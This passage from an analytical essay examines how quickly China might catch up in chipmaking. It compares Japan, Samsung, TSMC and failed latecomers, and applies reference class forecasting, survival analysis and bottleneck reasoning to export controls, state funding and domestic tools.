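| Customers | IBM and other American buyers | American computer makers | Nvidia, Qualcomm, Apple | Mostly Chinese companies | Longer (moderate) |
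| Talent | Strong company laboratories | Returnees and Japanese advisers | Returnees from American companies | Returnees and recruits from rivals, but few "US persons" | Unclear (weak) |
| State money | Research subsidies | Cheap loans, mostly before DRAM | Almost half the founding capital | National and local funds, very large in dollars | Shorter (moderate) |
| Home market | Large, with some protection | Small | Small | Very large, with pressure to buy Chinese | Shorter (moderate) |
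| Incumbents' response | Trade complaints | A price floor on its Japanese rivals | Little resistance | Export controls | Longer (strong) |

Export controls are the incumbents' response, and they are also the main reason China lacks tools, recent licences and some foreign customers. A forecaster who adds up the rows of the table would therefore count the controls more than once.

### Foreign technology

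In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (2024), Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues reviewed the industry's history and found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. They think this explains why China fell short with policies much like its neighbours'. Their finding doesn't prove that a country can't succeed without such technology, because few have tried, and those that did, such as East Germany, had other serious problems.

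The earlier latecomers got foreign technology on good terms. Japan's industry ministry, MITI, forced changes in favour of the Japanese company in 40 percent of the licensing deals it reviewed. The three South Korean chaebol that made chips formed 22 technology alliances with foreign companies in 1983–1985. China sought similar deals from the 1980s, but it had less to offer. Minnich, cited by Goldberg and colleagues, argues that until the 2010s foreign chipmakers had little reason to trade technology for access to China's market, because too few of the chips China bought went into products for its own consumers. Soon after the market became attractive enough for such trades, the United States tightened its export controls.

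American aims were different too. The Institute of Geoeconomics' *Looking back 20 years to learn lessons from the U.S.-Japan chip war* points out that Japan was a treaty ally without military ambitions comparable to China's. The United States argued with Japan over prices and market access, whereas the controls of October 2022 were meant to hold China back.

China lost foreign toolmakers' help as well as machines. According to *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a late-2024 study by the think tank CSIS, these companies used to help Chinese chipmakers plan fabs, install and repair equipment, and solve production problems. Industry sources told CSIS that some also did contract research on advanced processes.

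There is strong evidence that all this lengthens China's catch-up time. The size of the effect is much harder to estimate, because SMIC was already three or four years behind TSMC when it could still buy nearly everything except EUV machines.

### Learning from others

Economists have tried to measure how much chipmakers learn from one another. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, used quarterly data on 32 DRAM producers from 1974 to 1992, covering the generations from 4K to 16M. They had no data on costs, so they inferred them from prices and market shares with a model of how the companies competed. They then estimated how costs fell with experience, which they defined roughly as

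experience = own past output + s × other companies' past output.

On average, a company learned 28 percent as much from a chip made by another company in the same country as from one of its own, and 32 percent as much from a foreign company's chip. But its rivals together had usually made more than three times as many chips, so it got more of its experience from them than from its own fabs. Costs fell by about 20 percent each time experience doubled. *Learning by Doing and Spillovers* (Gruber, 1998) studied EPROMs, another type of memory chip, and also found that it made little difference whether the rivals were domestic or foreign.

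Goldberg and colleagues did a similar study of foundries, using 17,089 survey responses from 2004 to 2019 in which fabless companies reported what they paid for wafers. Counting only a foundry's own output of the same generation, they estimated that costs fell by 4.5 percent each time that output doubled. Including the foundry's experience with other generations raised the estimate to 12.4 percent, and including foreign foundries' experience raised it to 22.3 percent. A foundry learned about seven times as much from one of its own wafers as from a foreign one, so s was about 0.14.

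Isolation might raise a company's costs by cutting it off from what its rivals learn. Suppose a company has made one million chips of some generation and its rivals have made ten million. If it learns 30 percent as much from a rival's chip as from one of its own, it has the equivalent of four million chips' experience. Without its rivals it would have one million, which is two doublings less. Its costs would then be 56 percent higher at Irwin and Klenow's learning rate, or about 38 percent higher with Goldberg and colleagues' estimates.

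A real Chinese chipmaker would lose less than this, because it can still read papers, take rivals' chips apart, hire people and use the foreign machines it already owns. Neither study identifies how knowledge spreads. Goldberg and colleagues suspect it spreads through shared customers and suppliers, licences, joint research and the movement of engineers, and they stress that companies can choose to cut a country off. The controls do much more damage if most of the knowledge comes through toolmakers' engineers than if most of it comes from chips that anyone can buy and examine.

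Goldberg and colleagues infer foreign learning largely from latecomers such as China entering each generation at lower prices than the pioneers did. Early subsidies could produce the same pattern, although latecomers in other countries showed it too. Both studies also measure how cheaply companies make a generation of chips they can already make, so they are better evidence of SMIC's costs at 7 nm than of its chances of reaching 3 nm.

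Researchers disagree about whether experience making old chips helps firms make new ones. Irwin and Klenow found only weak signs of this in DRAM, but Gruber found it throughout EPROMs, and Goldberg and colleagues found it in foundries. SMIC, a foundry, may therefore benefit more from its large output of older chips than CXMT, a DRAM maker, does from its own.

*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* finds that yields improve because engineers deliberately work on them, rather than automatically with practice. Some of what they learn applies only to the plant where they developed the process, so a company loses it when it moves the process elsewhere. China should expect some of this loss if SMIC passes its 7 nm processes to Hua Hong.

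### State money

China's national chip fund, known as the Big Fund, started in 2014 with 139 billion yuan (Asia Society's *China's Big Fund 3.0*). The second phase raised 204 billion yuan (All About Industries' *China is investing significantly more money in its chip industry*), and the third raised 344 billion yuan, or $47.5 billion (Fortune, 2024). The three phases total about $95 billion at the same exchange rate.

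That is far more than any of the earlier programmes, but fabs have also become much more expensive. Bown and Wang (2024) put the cost of a new one at around $20 billion. The table compares each programme with the approximate cost of a leading fab at the time.

| Programme | State money | Cost of a leading fab | Equivalent in fabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's VLSI project, 1976–1980 | About $130 million | Under $10 million | More than 13 |
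| South Korea's 4M programme, 1986–1989 | About $50 million | About $100 million | 0.5 |
| TSMC's first three funding rounds, 1987–1988 | About $136 million, if the state kept its 48.3 percent share | About $100 million | 1.4 |
| Big Fund, three phases from 2014 | About $95 billion | About $20 billion | Nearly 5 |
| Rapidus, to June 2026 | About $16 billion | About $20 billion | 0.8 |

The Big Fund looks large by this measure but not unprecedented. The comparison is crude, because the Japanese and South Korean programmes paid for research, not plants, and fabs were cheaper when the Big Fund began. The Big Fund also isn't a pure subsidy, because it buys shares and gets part of its money from state-owned banks and other investors. The third phase runs for 15 years, so it will invest an average of about $3.2 billion a year, roughly SMIC's quarterly sales. Tom's Hardware's *China starts Big Fund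 III spending* reports that the first 93 billion yuan was for companies including makers of chip materials.

Local governments also spend heavily. Hefei's investment in CXMT is the best example, and Shanghai recently raised the capital of its third chip fund to 6 billion yuan, or about $870 million (DQIndia's *Shanghai IC Fund III reportedly expands 11-fold to RMB 6bn*). Goldberg and colleagues estimate that China's support for chips from 2010 to 2022, including local money, came to 4.2% of one year's GDP, compared with 5.1% for South Korea. They conclude that China is not an outlier.

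This conclusion is uncertain because the Chinese local figures come from a market research firm whose method is unknown, and most of the South Korean total is a single package announced in 2021. Spending relative to GDP is also the wrong measure for catching up, because a fab costs about as much in a small country as in a large one. China's $42 per $1,000 of GDP implies about $500 billion in total, enough for about 25 leading fabs.

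Goldberg and colleagues also estimated production subsidies indirectly, as the cost differences that wages, chip types and other measured factors could not explain. These unexplained differences made foundries' costs 6.3 percent lower in China than in Taiwan, close to the 6.6 percent for South Korea and 6.8 percent for Japan. But this method also counts the effects of any factors left out of the model as subsidies, and the data end in 2019.

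Individual companies can receive large amounts of direct support and tax relief. The toolmaker Naura received $1.3 billion from the state in 2021, according to CSIS. But the research organisation RAND finds that direct subsidies, tax breaks and government purchasing have levelled off or fallen since about 2022, as local budgets have tightened. RAND looked at Chinese technology policy generally, so support for chips may have held up better.

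State money should help China catch up faster, mainly because it lets companies keep investing while losing money, which SMIC could not do in 2009. It may matter less for CXMT from now on, since CXMT's operations generated nearly as much cash in the first half of 2026 as the Big Fund raised in its first phase.

### Engineers

China has recruited much as its predecessors did. SMIC hired from TSMC, CXMT from Qimonda and Micron, and the EUV project from ASML. In 2001 a senior Samsung engineer moved to Hynix, now SK Hynix, and set up Samsung's mass-production system there, which Shin considers crucial to Hynix's recovery in the mid-2000s. Hynix already had fabs and experienced staff, as Samsung's foundry did when Liang arrived and as SMIC and CXMT do now.

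Some earlier ways of getting engineers are now harder for China. In the 1980s the South Korean chaebol bought American companies partly for their scientists and engineers. Chinese investors also bought into foreign technology companies, but Goldberg and colleagues note that such deals have come under closer scrutiny since the mid-2010s. The "US persons" rule makes it difficult for a Chinese-born engineer with an American passport or green card to return to China and work on advanced chips. This could be a serious loss, because TSMC and Samsung relied on people with long American careers. Industry sources told CSIS that Chinese customers now ask foreign toolmakers to remove US citizens from their supply chains.

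China can train more of its own people than South Korea or Taiwan could. Keun Lee, an economist at Seoul National University, writes in an article republished by interest.co.nz (2022) that China's share of journal articles on information technology rose from 22.4 percent in 2013 to nearly 40 percent in 2018. The American share fell from over 20 percent to 16 percent. Article counts are a reasonable measure of research talent but a poor measure of manufacturing experience, and engineers cannot yet get experience making 3 nm chips at any Chinese fab.

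It isn't clear which effect is larger. There are many stories about individual recruits but little evidence on how many experienced engineers China has gained or lost.

### Customers at home

Chinese chipmakers now have something like a guaranteed buyer at home, which South Korea and Taiwan never had. Such a buyer can help a young industry survive its worst years. In 1965 the American military bought 72 percent of all integrated circuits produced, which let companies learn to mass-produce them, according to Goldberg and colleagues. *China chip substitution accelerates as chill effect looms* (Liu, 2026) cites market sources who say that China's large AI companies are buying more domestic AI chips and that Beijing is pressing them to use more. SMIC already gets about nine-tenths of its revenue from China.

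However, captive customers may tolerate worse chips. IBM found a fault in Hitachi's memory, and Qualcomm told TSMC that its packaging was far too expensive. Both customers could have bought elsewhere. Huawei is a demanding designer and needs the best chips it can get, but it can't threaten to move to TSMC. China's home market should still shorten its catch-up time, since sales to Huawei are much better for SMIC than no sales.

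### Entering later than Samsung

China's chipmakers also face stronger incumbents than Samsung did. Shin gave four reasons why no country had overtaken South Korea in memory since the 1990s.

The first condition that differs is investment. From 1993 to 2000, Samsung invested an average of $1.13 billion a year in DRAM, 4.7 times the average of its four main Japanese rivals. In earlier changes of leadership, challengers had moved to larger wafers before the leaders did, but with 12-inch wafers the leader, Samsung, moved first, starting mass production in 2001. By its own figures, 12-inch wafers produced 2.3 times as much as 8-inch wafers for 1.3 times the investment, which cut its investment per chip by more than 40 percent.

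Samsung also learned to use techniques from later generations on chips it was already selling. It shrank its 16M chip from 127 square millimeters in 1991 to 93 in 1993 and 60 at the end of 1995. A latecomer that had just matched the original chip by then would have got fewer than half as many chips from each wafer as Samsung.

Flash memory also helped Samsung, which could make it on old DRAM lines and so get more years out of expensive equipment. Finally, DRAM became less of a commodity. About ten technical standards applied to DRAM in the early 1990s, while about 330 applied to the DDR2 type alone. The leading companies helped set these standards, so they knew what to build earlier than their rivals did.

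CXMT's record supports some parts of Shin's argument better than others. Standards don't seem to have been much of an obstacle, since CXMT is nearly level with its rivals in adopting the newest standard for phones. Investment was a real barrier, but CXMT overcame it through Hefei's money and then the 2026 shortage. CXMT is furthest behind in shrinking its chips, which is why each bit costs it more to make. South Korean companies also still lead in DRAM, more than thirty years after Samsung overtook Toshiba. Shin's argument therefore gives fairly good reason to expect that taking the lead will be slow, but less reason to expect slow entry into the market.

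Keun Lee takes a similar view of China but sees more chance of success. He argues that latecomers in memory can't start with cheap, outdated products, because a newer chip costs about the same as an old one or less. They have to leap ahead to a new generation, as Samsung did. This requires a technology that develops predictably and access to foreign know-how, and China is losing that access.

He thought China could earn money on mature logic chips for products such as cars, find a technical path that relied less on Western machines, and draw on its growing strength in science. He also thought the United States might relax its restrictions to reduce inflation, but it tightened them sharply four months later.

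The first opening has worked fairly well, since SMIC earns most of its record revenue from older chips. The second has produced less than Lee hoped. His example was using deep ultraviolet lithography in place of EUV. SMIC has done this with great skill, but it is only extending a method that TSMC had already moved beyond. Lee's claim that outdated memory chips are "virtually worthless" did not hold in 2026, when CXMT made enormous profits on ordinary DRAM, though it may hold again once the shortage ends.

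### Do the controls help Chinese toolmakers?

Critics say the controls defeat their own purpose. A toolmaker improves its machines by watching them run in busy fabs, and the controls gave Chinese toolmakers customers that would otherwise have bought abroad.

Recent sales figures support the critics. *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026) reports that the Chinese share of tools installed in China rose from about 25 percent in 2024 to about 35 percent in 2025. *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026) also gives 35 percent, but only about 23 percent by value of sales, presumably because Chinese tools are cheaper. CSIS calculated a share by value of 9.6 percent for 2023 and cited another estimate of 15 percent. These figures may not be strictly comparable, but even starting from 15 percent, the share by value grew by half in about two years.

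*Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Tavenner, 2026), an analysis for a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that in 2025 Chinese companies gained market share in ion implanters and in machines for deposition, etching and cleaning, but lost share in every major category of tool for assembly, testing and packaging. Since the export controls mainly concern fab tools, this pattern fits the idea that the controls helped Chinese toolmakers. But the controls are tightest on lithography, which remains one of China's weakest areas.

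The controls were only one cause of the growth. 이 also credits a worldwide shortage of chipmaking equipment, which sent Chinese buyers to domestic suppliers. In Electronics360's *Export controls slowed China's chip ambitions. They didn't stop them* (2026), a TrendForce analyst says that Chinese authorities now require new fabs to use a minimum share of domestic equipment to get a construction permit. Beijing might have imposed such a rule even without the controls. As CSIS points out, China was already aiming for self-sufficiency in 2006, and a 2015 roadmap set detailed targets for domestic tools.

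CSIS gives several other reasons not to credit the controls for the progress of Chinese toolmakers. Research spending by China's eight largest listed toolmakers grew very fast both before and after the controls, and its growth has slowed somewhat since 2021. China also came to dominate solar cells, and the machines that make them, without American controls. Until October 2022, Chinese toolmakers could legally buy American components and expert advice, so the controls took away help as well as competition.

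The controls may have delayed some orders for Chinese tools, because chipmakers stocked up on foreign ones while they could. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and another Dutch toolmaker, ASM, said their Chinese customers were struggling to absorb everything they had bought. The jump in Chinese toolmakers' share came in 2025, after CSIS finished its study, and delayed orders could explain part of it.

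Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's main maker of flash memory, is a good test of both arguments. In 2019, according to a report that CSIS cites, more than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers were working full-time on replacing American equipment. No significant controls applied to YMTC then, so it was acting out of fear of future ones. If that fear was enough, relaxing the controls now probably wouldn't send Chinese chipmakers back to foreign suppliers for good. *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* (Li, 2026) reports that by November 2026 YMTC was aiming for 70 percent domestic tools, but it still depended on foreign ones for its advanced chips.

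TrendForce sees a similar limit in logic chips. It reports that SMIC's yields are getting worse as the company relies more on repeated patterning, and it expects gradual improvement over the next five years rather than a sudden leap to the most advanced chips. China has also missed a deadline in its 2015 roadmap, which called for domestic immersion machines before 2025 and domestic EUV machines before 2030. Production of immersion machines only began in 2026.

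Some commentators claim more than this evidence supports. In *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, Hale (2026) relays a report that Chinese companies benefited from the restrictions. That is believable for etching and cleaning, but not yet for lithography. In *China's advanced-chip gap could close well before its lithography gap does*, Yu (2026) makes a more interesting argument, since Chinese fabs already own many foreign scanners and can use them alongside domestic tools. This could greatly increase China's output of 7 nm chips, but it would not bring parity.

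So far the controls have probably slowed China's progress in advanced chips and sped up its progress in most fab tools other than lithography. The evidence for the slowdown is stronger, because SMIC's lack of EUV directly and measurably affects its costs and output. The gains in tools could eventually outweigh the slowdown, but only if Chinese lithography machines become good enough for production, since a fab can't print an advanced chip with better etchers and cleaners alone.

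## What forecast the cases support

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, breaks reference class forecasting into three steps. The forecaster chooses a class of past cases, finds the distribution of their outcomes, and judges where the new case falls in that distribution.

Flyvbjerg developed the method on transport projects. On average, rail projects had cost 44.7 percent more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8 percent more, and roads 20.4 percent more. Forecasts had not become more accurate over the 70 years the data covered. A planner could therefore raise a new railway's budget by the percentage that similar railways had overrun theirs. In 2004 the British government adopted the method for appraising large transport projects.

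There are far fewer cases in semiconductors. Flyvbjerg calls for credible data on enough projects to support statistical conclusions, and *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* describes getting such data as the hardest part of the method. Kahneman and Tversky warn that estimates of a distribution's extremes are especially unreliable when data are sparse. A handful of latecomers might suggest a typical catch-up time, but they are too few to show whether China's chance of catching up within five years is 1 percent or 10 percent.

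Knowing a lot about China doesn't make up for this. Kahneman and Tversky suggest estimating the weight r that case details deserve by asking how often an expert could correctly pick which of two cases would do better:

r ≈ 2 × (share of pairs ranked correctly) − 1.

An analyst who could tell which of two latecomers would catch up sooner 70 percent of the time would have an r of about 0.4. The range of uncertainty for the single case is then

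range for the case = range for the class × √(1 − r²),

which is 92 percent of the range for the class. In other words, this analyst's detailed knowledge should narrow the forecast by only 8 percent.

### How the dates move the answer

| Case | Starting event | Years to parity | Years to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan in memory | VLSI project, 1976 | 4 | 5 |
| Japan in memory | First DRAM, 1971 | 9 | 10 |
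| Samsung in memory | Decision to make DRAM, 1983 | 6 | 9 |
| Samsung in memory | Purchase of Korea Semiconductor, 1974 | 15 | 18 |
| TSMC | Founding, 1987 | 12 | 31 |
| TSMC | RCA agreement, 1976 | 23 | 42 |
| **Median, later starts** | | **6** | **9** |
| **Median, earlier starts** | | **15** | **18** |

Catching up here means leading in 64K chips for Japan, leading in DRAM sales for Samsung, and being ahead of Intel for TSMC. The end dates for Samsung are fairly secure. *Creating First-Mover Advantages* (Shin and Jang, 2005) dates its lead in DRAM technology to 1992, and Dataquest figures cited by the South Korean trade outlet The Elec make it the largest DRAM seller from the same year. The start dates matter much more, because depending on which ones a forecaster chooses, the same three successes can support a median catch-up time of anywhere from 6 to 18 years.

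The median also doesn't show the biggest disagreement in the table. Counting from the later starts, the median time to the lead is 9 years, and it would still be 9 if TSMC's 31 years were replaced by its 12 years to parity. The mean would fall from 15 years to less than 9. With three cases, neither average is very useful without the individual figures.

The size of China's current gap also depends on the measure. *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (Lee, 2026) cites SemiAnalysis's judgement that Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro, released in late 2025, performed like a flagship Android phone chip from three years earlier. SMIC made it with a process that was about five years behind.

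Kahneman and Tversky suggest changing the unit when cases are hard to compare. For example, development projects in different technologies have very different costs, but their percentage overruns may be similar. For chips, one could use the speed at which a latecomer reduces its lag:

years to parity = lag still to close ÷ lag closed per year.

Samsung went from about four years behind the leaders in late 1983 to within a year of them in 1989, closing about half a year of the gap per year. CXMT is about five years behind in process technology, so it would have to close four of those years to get as near. At Samsung's speed this would take eight years, until 2034. But CXMT's process lag hasn't clearly shrunk yet. SMIC's has grown since 2002, so extrapolating its trend gives no catch-up date.

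### Adding the failures

Samsung, Japan and TSMC can't show how long latecomers take in general, because of selection bias. Survival analysis can also use attempts to catch up that ended without reaching parity or have not reached it yet. These attempts are right-censored, like patients who are still alive when a medical study ends and are known only to have lived at least that long.

The next table has one attempt for each country and type of chip, so it leaves out UMC and the other two South Korean memory makers. It also leaves out China, which is the case to be forecast, and the Soviet Union, whose effort has no clear starting date. A plus sign marks a censored time.

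| Attempt | Start | End of observation | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapidus | 2022 | Unfinished in 2026 | 4+ |
| Samsung in memory | 1983 | Parity, 1989 | 6 |
| Japan in memory | 1971 | Parity, 1980 | 9 |
| Samsung in contract logic | 2005 | Parity, 2014, later lost | 9 |
| TSMC | 1987 | Parity, 1999, later lost for a time | 12 |
| East Germany | 1977 | Reunification, 1990 | 13+ |
| Malaysia | 1985 | State wafer laboratory closed by 2001 | 16+ |
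| Taiwan in memory | 1989 | Failure of the merger plan, 2009 | 20+ |
| Chartered Semiconductor | 1987 | Merger into GlobalFoundries, 2010 | 23+ |

The standard calculation, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, starts with every attempt short of parity. At each time when one or more attempts succeed, it multiplies:

new share short of parity = old share × (1 − successes at that time ÷ attempts still under observation).

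Rapidus leaves the count after four years, so eight attempts remain. One of the eight reached parity after six years, which leaves 87.5 percent still short of parity. Two of the remaining seven reached it after nine years, which lowers that share to 62.5 percent (87.5 × 5/7). TSMC, one of five still under observation at twelve years, reached parity then, which lowers the share to 50 percent, where it stays because no attempt in the table succeeded later.

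The four successes took a median of nine years to catch up. Including the failures raises the median to twelve, but that understates the difference. After twelve years, all four successes had caught up, but only half of the full set had. Suppose we add one more failed attempt that lasted longer than twelve years, such as China's own first attempt, which fell behind between 1980 and 1995. That would leave 56 percent short of parity, so there would be no median.

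Some of the debatable dates in the table don't affect the result. For example, Lin's *The memory industry (3)* dates the start of Taiwan's DRAM industry to the mid-1990s, which would cut its 20 years to about 15. Others affect it a great deal. If Samsung's count in memory starts in 1974 and TSMC's in 1976, the median rises from 12 years to 23, and the last step depends on only two attempts, TSMC and Chartered.

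The Kaplan–Meier estimate also assumes that attempts that drop out of the count would have had the same chance of success as those that remained. This is clearly wrong for Chartered and East Germany, which stopped partly because they were failing. The error doesn't affect the 50 percent figure, because every failed attempt lasted longer than TSMC took to succeed. But the estimate is not evidence that Malaysia would have had a decent chance if it had kept going.

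These eight attempts aren't a random sample, because the failures included are the ones that people wrote about. Even if they were, four successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 16 to 84 percent, using a 95 percent confidence interval.

### Four starting dates for China

China's catch-up could be dated from 2000, when Richard Chang founded SMIC, or from 2014, when the government set up its national chip fund. The national guideline of June 2014 also called for the industry's revenue to grow by more than 20 percent a year, according to SEMI, the chip equipment industry's association. For memory, a natural starting point is 2016, when CXMT was founded. The latest plausible starting point is October 2022, when the United States imposed broad export controls.

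The 2022 start date is the hardest to defend for chipmaking as a whole, because it leaves out two decades of slow progress. Culpium's *China's Chip Self-Sufficiency in One Chart* rejects the idea that American restrictions prompted China's drive for its own chip industry, and its author says he has followed Beijing's ambitions since 2001. The 2022 date makes more sense for domestic tools, because Chinese chipmakers had little reason to buy them while they could get better ones abroad.

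For imported tools, the table shows when China would reach parity from each starting date if it took the median time of the successes alone (9 years) or of all the attempts (12 years). No past case shows how long catching up with domestic tools takes, so the last column uses the AI Futures Project's figure of 23 years from the start of industrial EUV development to 5 nm production.

| Start of China's count | Imported tools, successes only | Imported tools, all attempts | Domestic tools, 5 nm with EUV |
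|---|---|---|---|
| 2000, SMIC | 2009 | 2012 | 2023 |
| 2014, national fund | 2023 | 2026 | 2037 |
| 2016, CXMT | 2025 | 2028 | 2039 |
| 2022, broad controls | 2031 | 2034 | 2045 |

These dates show how sensitive the method is to its inputs and are not a prediction. Five of the eight dates for imported tools have already arrived, but China has not reached parity. The two columns for imported tools are based on successful cases in which chipmakers could buy the best machines available, which Chinese chipmakers can't. The last column is based on a single case and uses a lower target, 5 nm, which is already well behind the frontier.

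An attempt that has been running for years needs a different calculation, because it has already outlasted the fastest successes:

chance of parity by a later date = 1 − (share short of parity at that date ÷ share short of parity now).

CXMT is ten years old, an age at which 62.5 percent of attempts had not yet reached parity. The share falls to 50 percent at twelve years, so CXMT's chance of reaching parity by 2028 would be 20 percent. This figure comes entirely from TSMC, the one success among the five attempts that lasted that long, and it looks much too high for a company about five years behind in process. The method gives no estimate for SMIC, which is 26 years old, because no attempt in the table lasted that long. Counting from 2022 instead of the founding year gives an even chance of parity by 2034.

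For domestic tools, the record of complete failure is also less informative than it sounds. Japan, South Korea, East Germany and the Soviet Union could all be counted as failed attempts to equip a frontier fab without foreign machines, but four failures in a row would still happen 5 percent of the time if each attempt had a 53 percent chance of success. The precedents therefore can't rule out Chinese success, and the reasons for pessimism come instead from what the machines have to do.

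### How analysts have used the precedents

Dan Hutcheson has probably used these analogies the most persistently. In 2015 he judged that China would not produce rivals to the leading toolmakers in the foreseeable future, and he later wrote that this judgement "has proven optimistic".

The word is odd for such a gloomy answer, but he presumably meant that China had done even worse than he expected. He was right about the dates his audience had asked about, 2020 and 2025, because no Chinese company was a serious competitor in advanced lithography by either. "Not in the foreseeable future" can't really be tested after 2025. He kept the same forecast, and it will become harder to judge as Aishengna delivers more immersion machines.

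Hutcheson (2023) wrote in the *25th Anniversary Issue of The Chip Insider* that Japan overcame American dominance in lithography tools less than ten years after starting its VLSI project, while China had been trying for some 50 years, since the 1980s. He called this fivefold difference critical evidence that China would fail, and blamed central planning, under which officials report good news to their superiors and hide the bad.

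Hutcheson's multiple of five is wrong even on his own dates, because 1980 was only 43 years before 2023. It also depends heavily on which events start the count. Counting from SMEE's founding in 2002, China had been working on lithography for 21 years by 2023. Canon released its first lithography machine in 1970, about 15 years before Nikon overtook the American leader, so on those dates China had taken 1.4 times as long as Japan. China's attempt is also still under way, and a long wait lowers the odds of success but doesn't show that the attempt has failed. Hutcheson's argument about central planning might still be right, but it needs evidence other than the time taken.

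Hutcheson had some reason to trust comparisons with Japan, since he had predicted in 1988 that Japan's rise would peak and turn into a long decline in the 1990s. His tone on China later softened a little. In *Re-globalization and the rise of vertical supply chains*, he described China's progress over the decade since "Made in China 2025" as slow but steady.

Sceptics also have a fairly good record in memory. IC Insights' *Can We Believe The Hype About China's Domestic IC Production Plans?* (2019) disputed headlines calling China "unstoppable" and predicting that it would soon match Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron in both output and technology. Seven years later, CXMT has not matched any of them in output or technology. But it does have 9 percent of the world's DRAM revenue, so it would have been wrong to conclude that China would remain unimportant in memory.

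### Forecasting the bottlenecks instead

The alternative is to ask when China will solve each technical problem that holds it back. This approach can directly account for the refusal to sell EUV machines. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, took it when he said that the EUV ban would leave China 10 to 15 years behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind*. He knows the machines well, but we can't work out from a lag of 10 to 15 years when China will catch up. ASML may also want governments to believe that the EUV ban is enough and that they needn't restrict its older machines further.

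If several bottlenecks all have to be solved, the slowest one sets the date:

date of a working industry = latest of the dates for each essential part.

Suppose a Chinese EUV machine needs five separate advances, in its light source, mirrors, stages, masks and photoresist, and each has an 80 percent chance of being ready by 2035. If these chances are independent, the chance that all five will be ready is only 33 percent. An optimistic report about one component is therefore weak evidence that the whole machine will be ready. The true figure would probably be higher than 33 percent, because a well-funded national programme that succeeds with mirrors is more likely to succeed with stages too.

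Forecasters can also overrate a bottleneck, as SMIC's progress without EUV shows. When they list obstacles, they tend to leave out ways around them, as well as obstacles that nobody has met yet.

Much of the evidence is also secret. In March 2025, *The irresistible whispers about China's semiconductor progress* (van Gerven, 2025) dismissed a rumour that Huawei and SMIC would start trial production with an EUV machine that year. It pointed out that no Chinese company was publicly known to have mastered even dry lithography at the 193 nm wavelength, let alone immersion. It was right about the rumour, but six months later SMIC was reportedly testing a Chinese immersion machine. The article fairly summarised what was publicly known, but that information was probably out of date.

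Experts are also too sure of themselves. Kahneman and Tversky reviewed studies in which people gave ranges they were 98 percent sure contained the right answer. In most of the studies, the answer fell outside the range more than a quarter of the time. Weather forecasters, who see similar conditions repeatedly and soon learn how each forecast turned out, were an exception. Nobody gets such practice at forecasting EUV machines. Experts are overconfident partly because they assume normal conditions without saying so. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* describes the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress that cleared committee in April 2026 and would restrict servicing of the ASML machines already in Chinese fabs. A forecast of SMIC's output that assumes continued servicing would be badly wrong if the bill passed.

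The best reason to keep using the precedents is that their catch-up times already include surprises. Flyvbjerg argues that such comparisons help most with projects that are new to the people attempting them but use well-known technology. Making advanced chips on imported machines fits that description well, but making EUV machines fits it only partly, because the technology is known but only one company has made it work commercially.

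Relying on the precedents also limits how much forecasters' motives can bias a forecast. Flyvbjerg distinguishes honest optimism from strategic misrepresentation, in which planners shade a forecast to win approval and money. Chinese toolmakers seeking state funds and American officials defending export controls both have reasons to shade theirs. They can't change when TSMC caught up, but they can make the process look longer or shorter by counting from 1976 or 1987.

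For chips made with imported tools, it seems reasonable to start from the full set of attempts, which gives an even chance of success with wide uncertainty, and then lower the odds because China can't buy EUV machines. For domestic tools, the forecast should depend mostly on the bottlenecks, since there are so few precedents. The AI Futures Project, whose forecast combines the two approaches, advises forecasters to pay less attention to announcements and more to whether Chinese fabs use domestic machines on real wafers. Forecasters could check that within a year or two, while the comparison with TSMC will take decades to settle.
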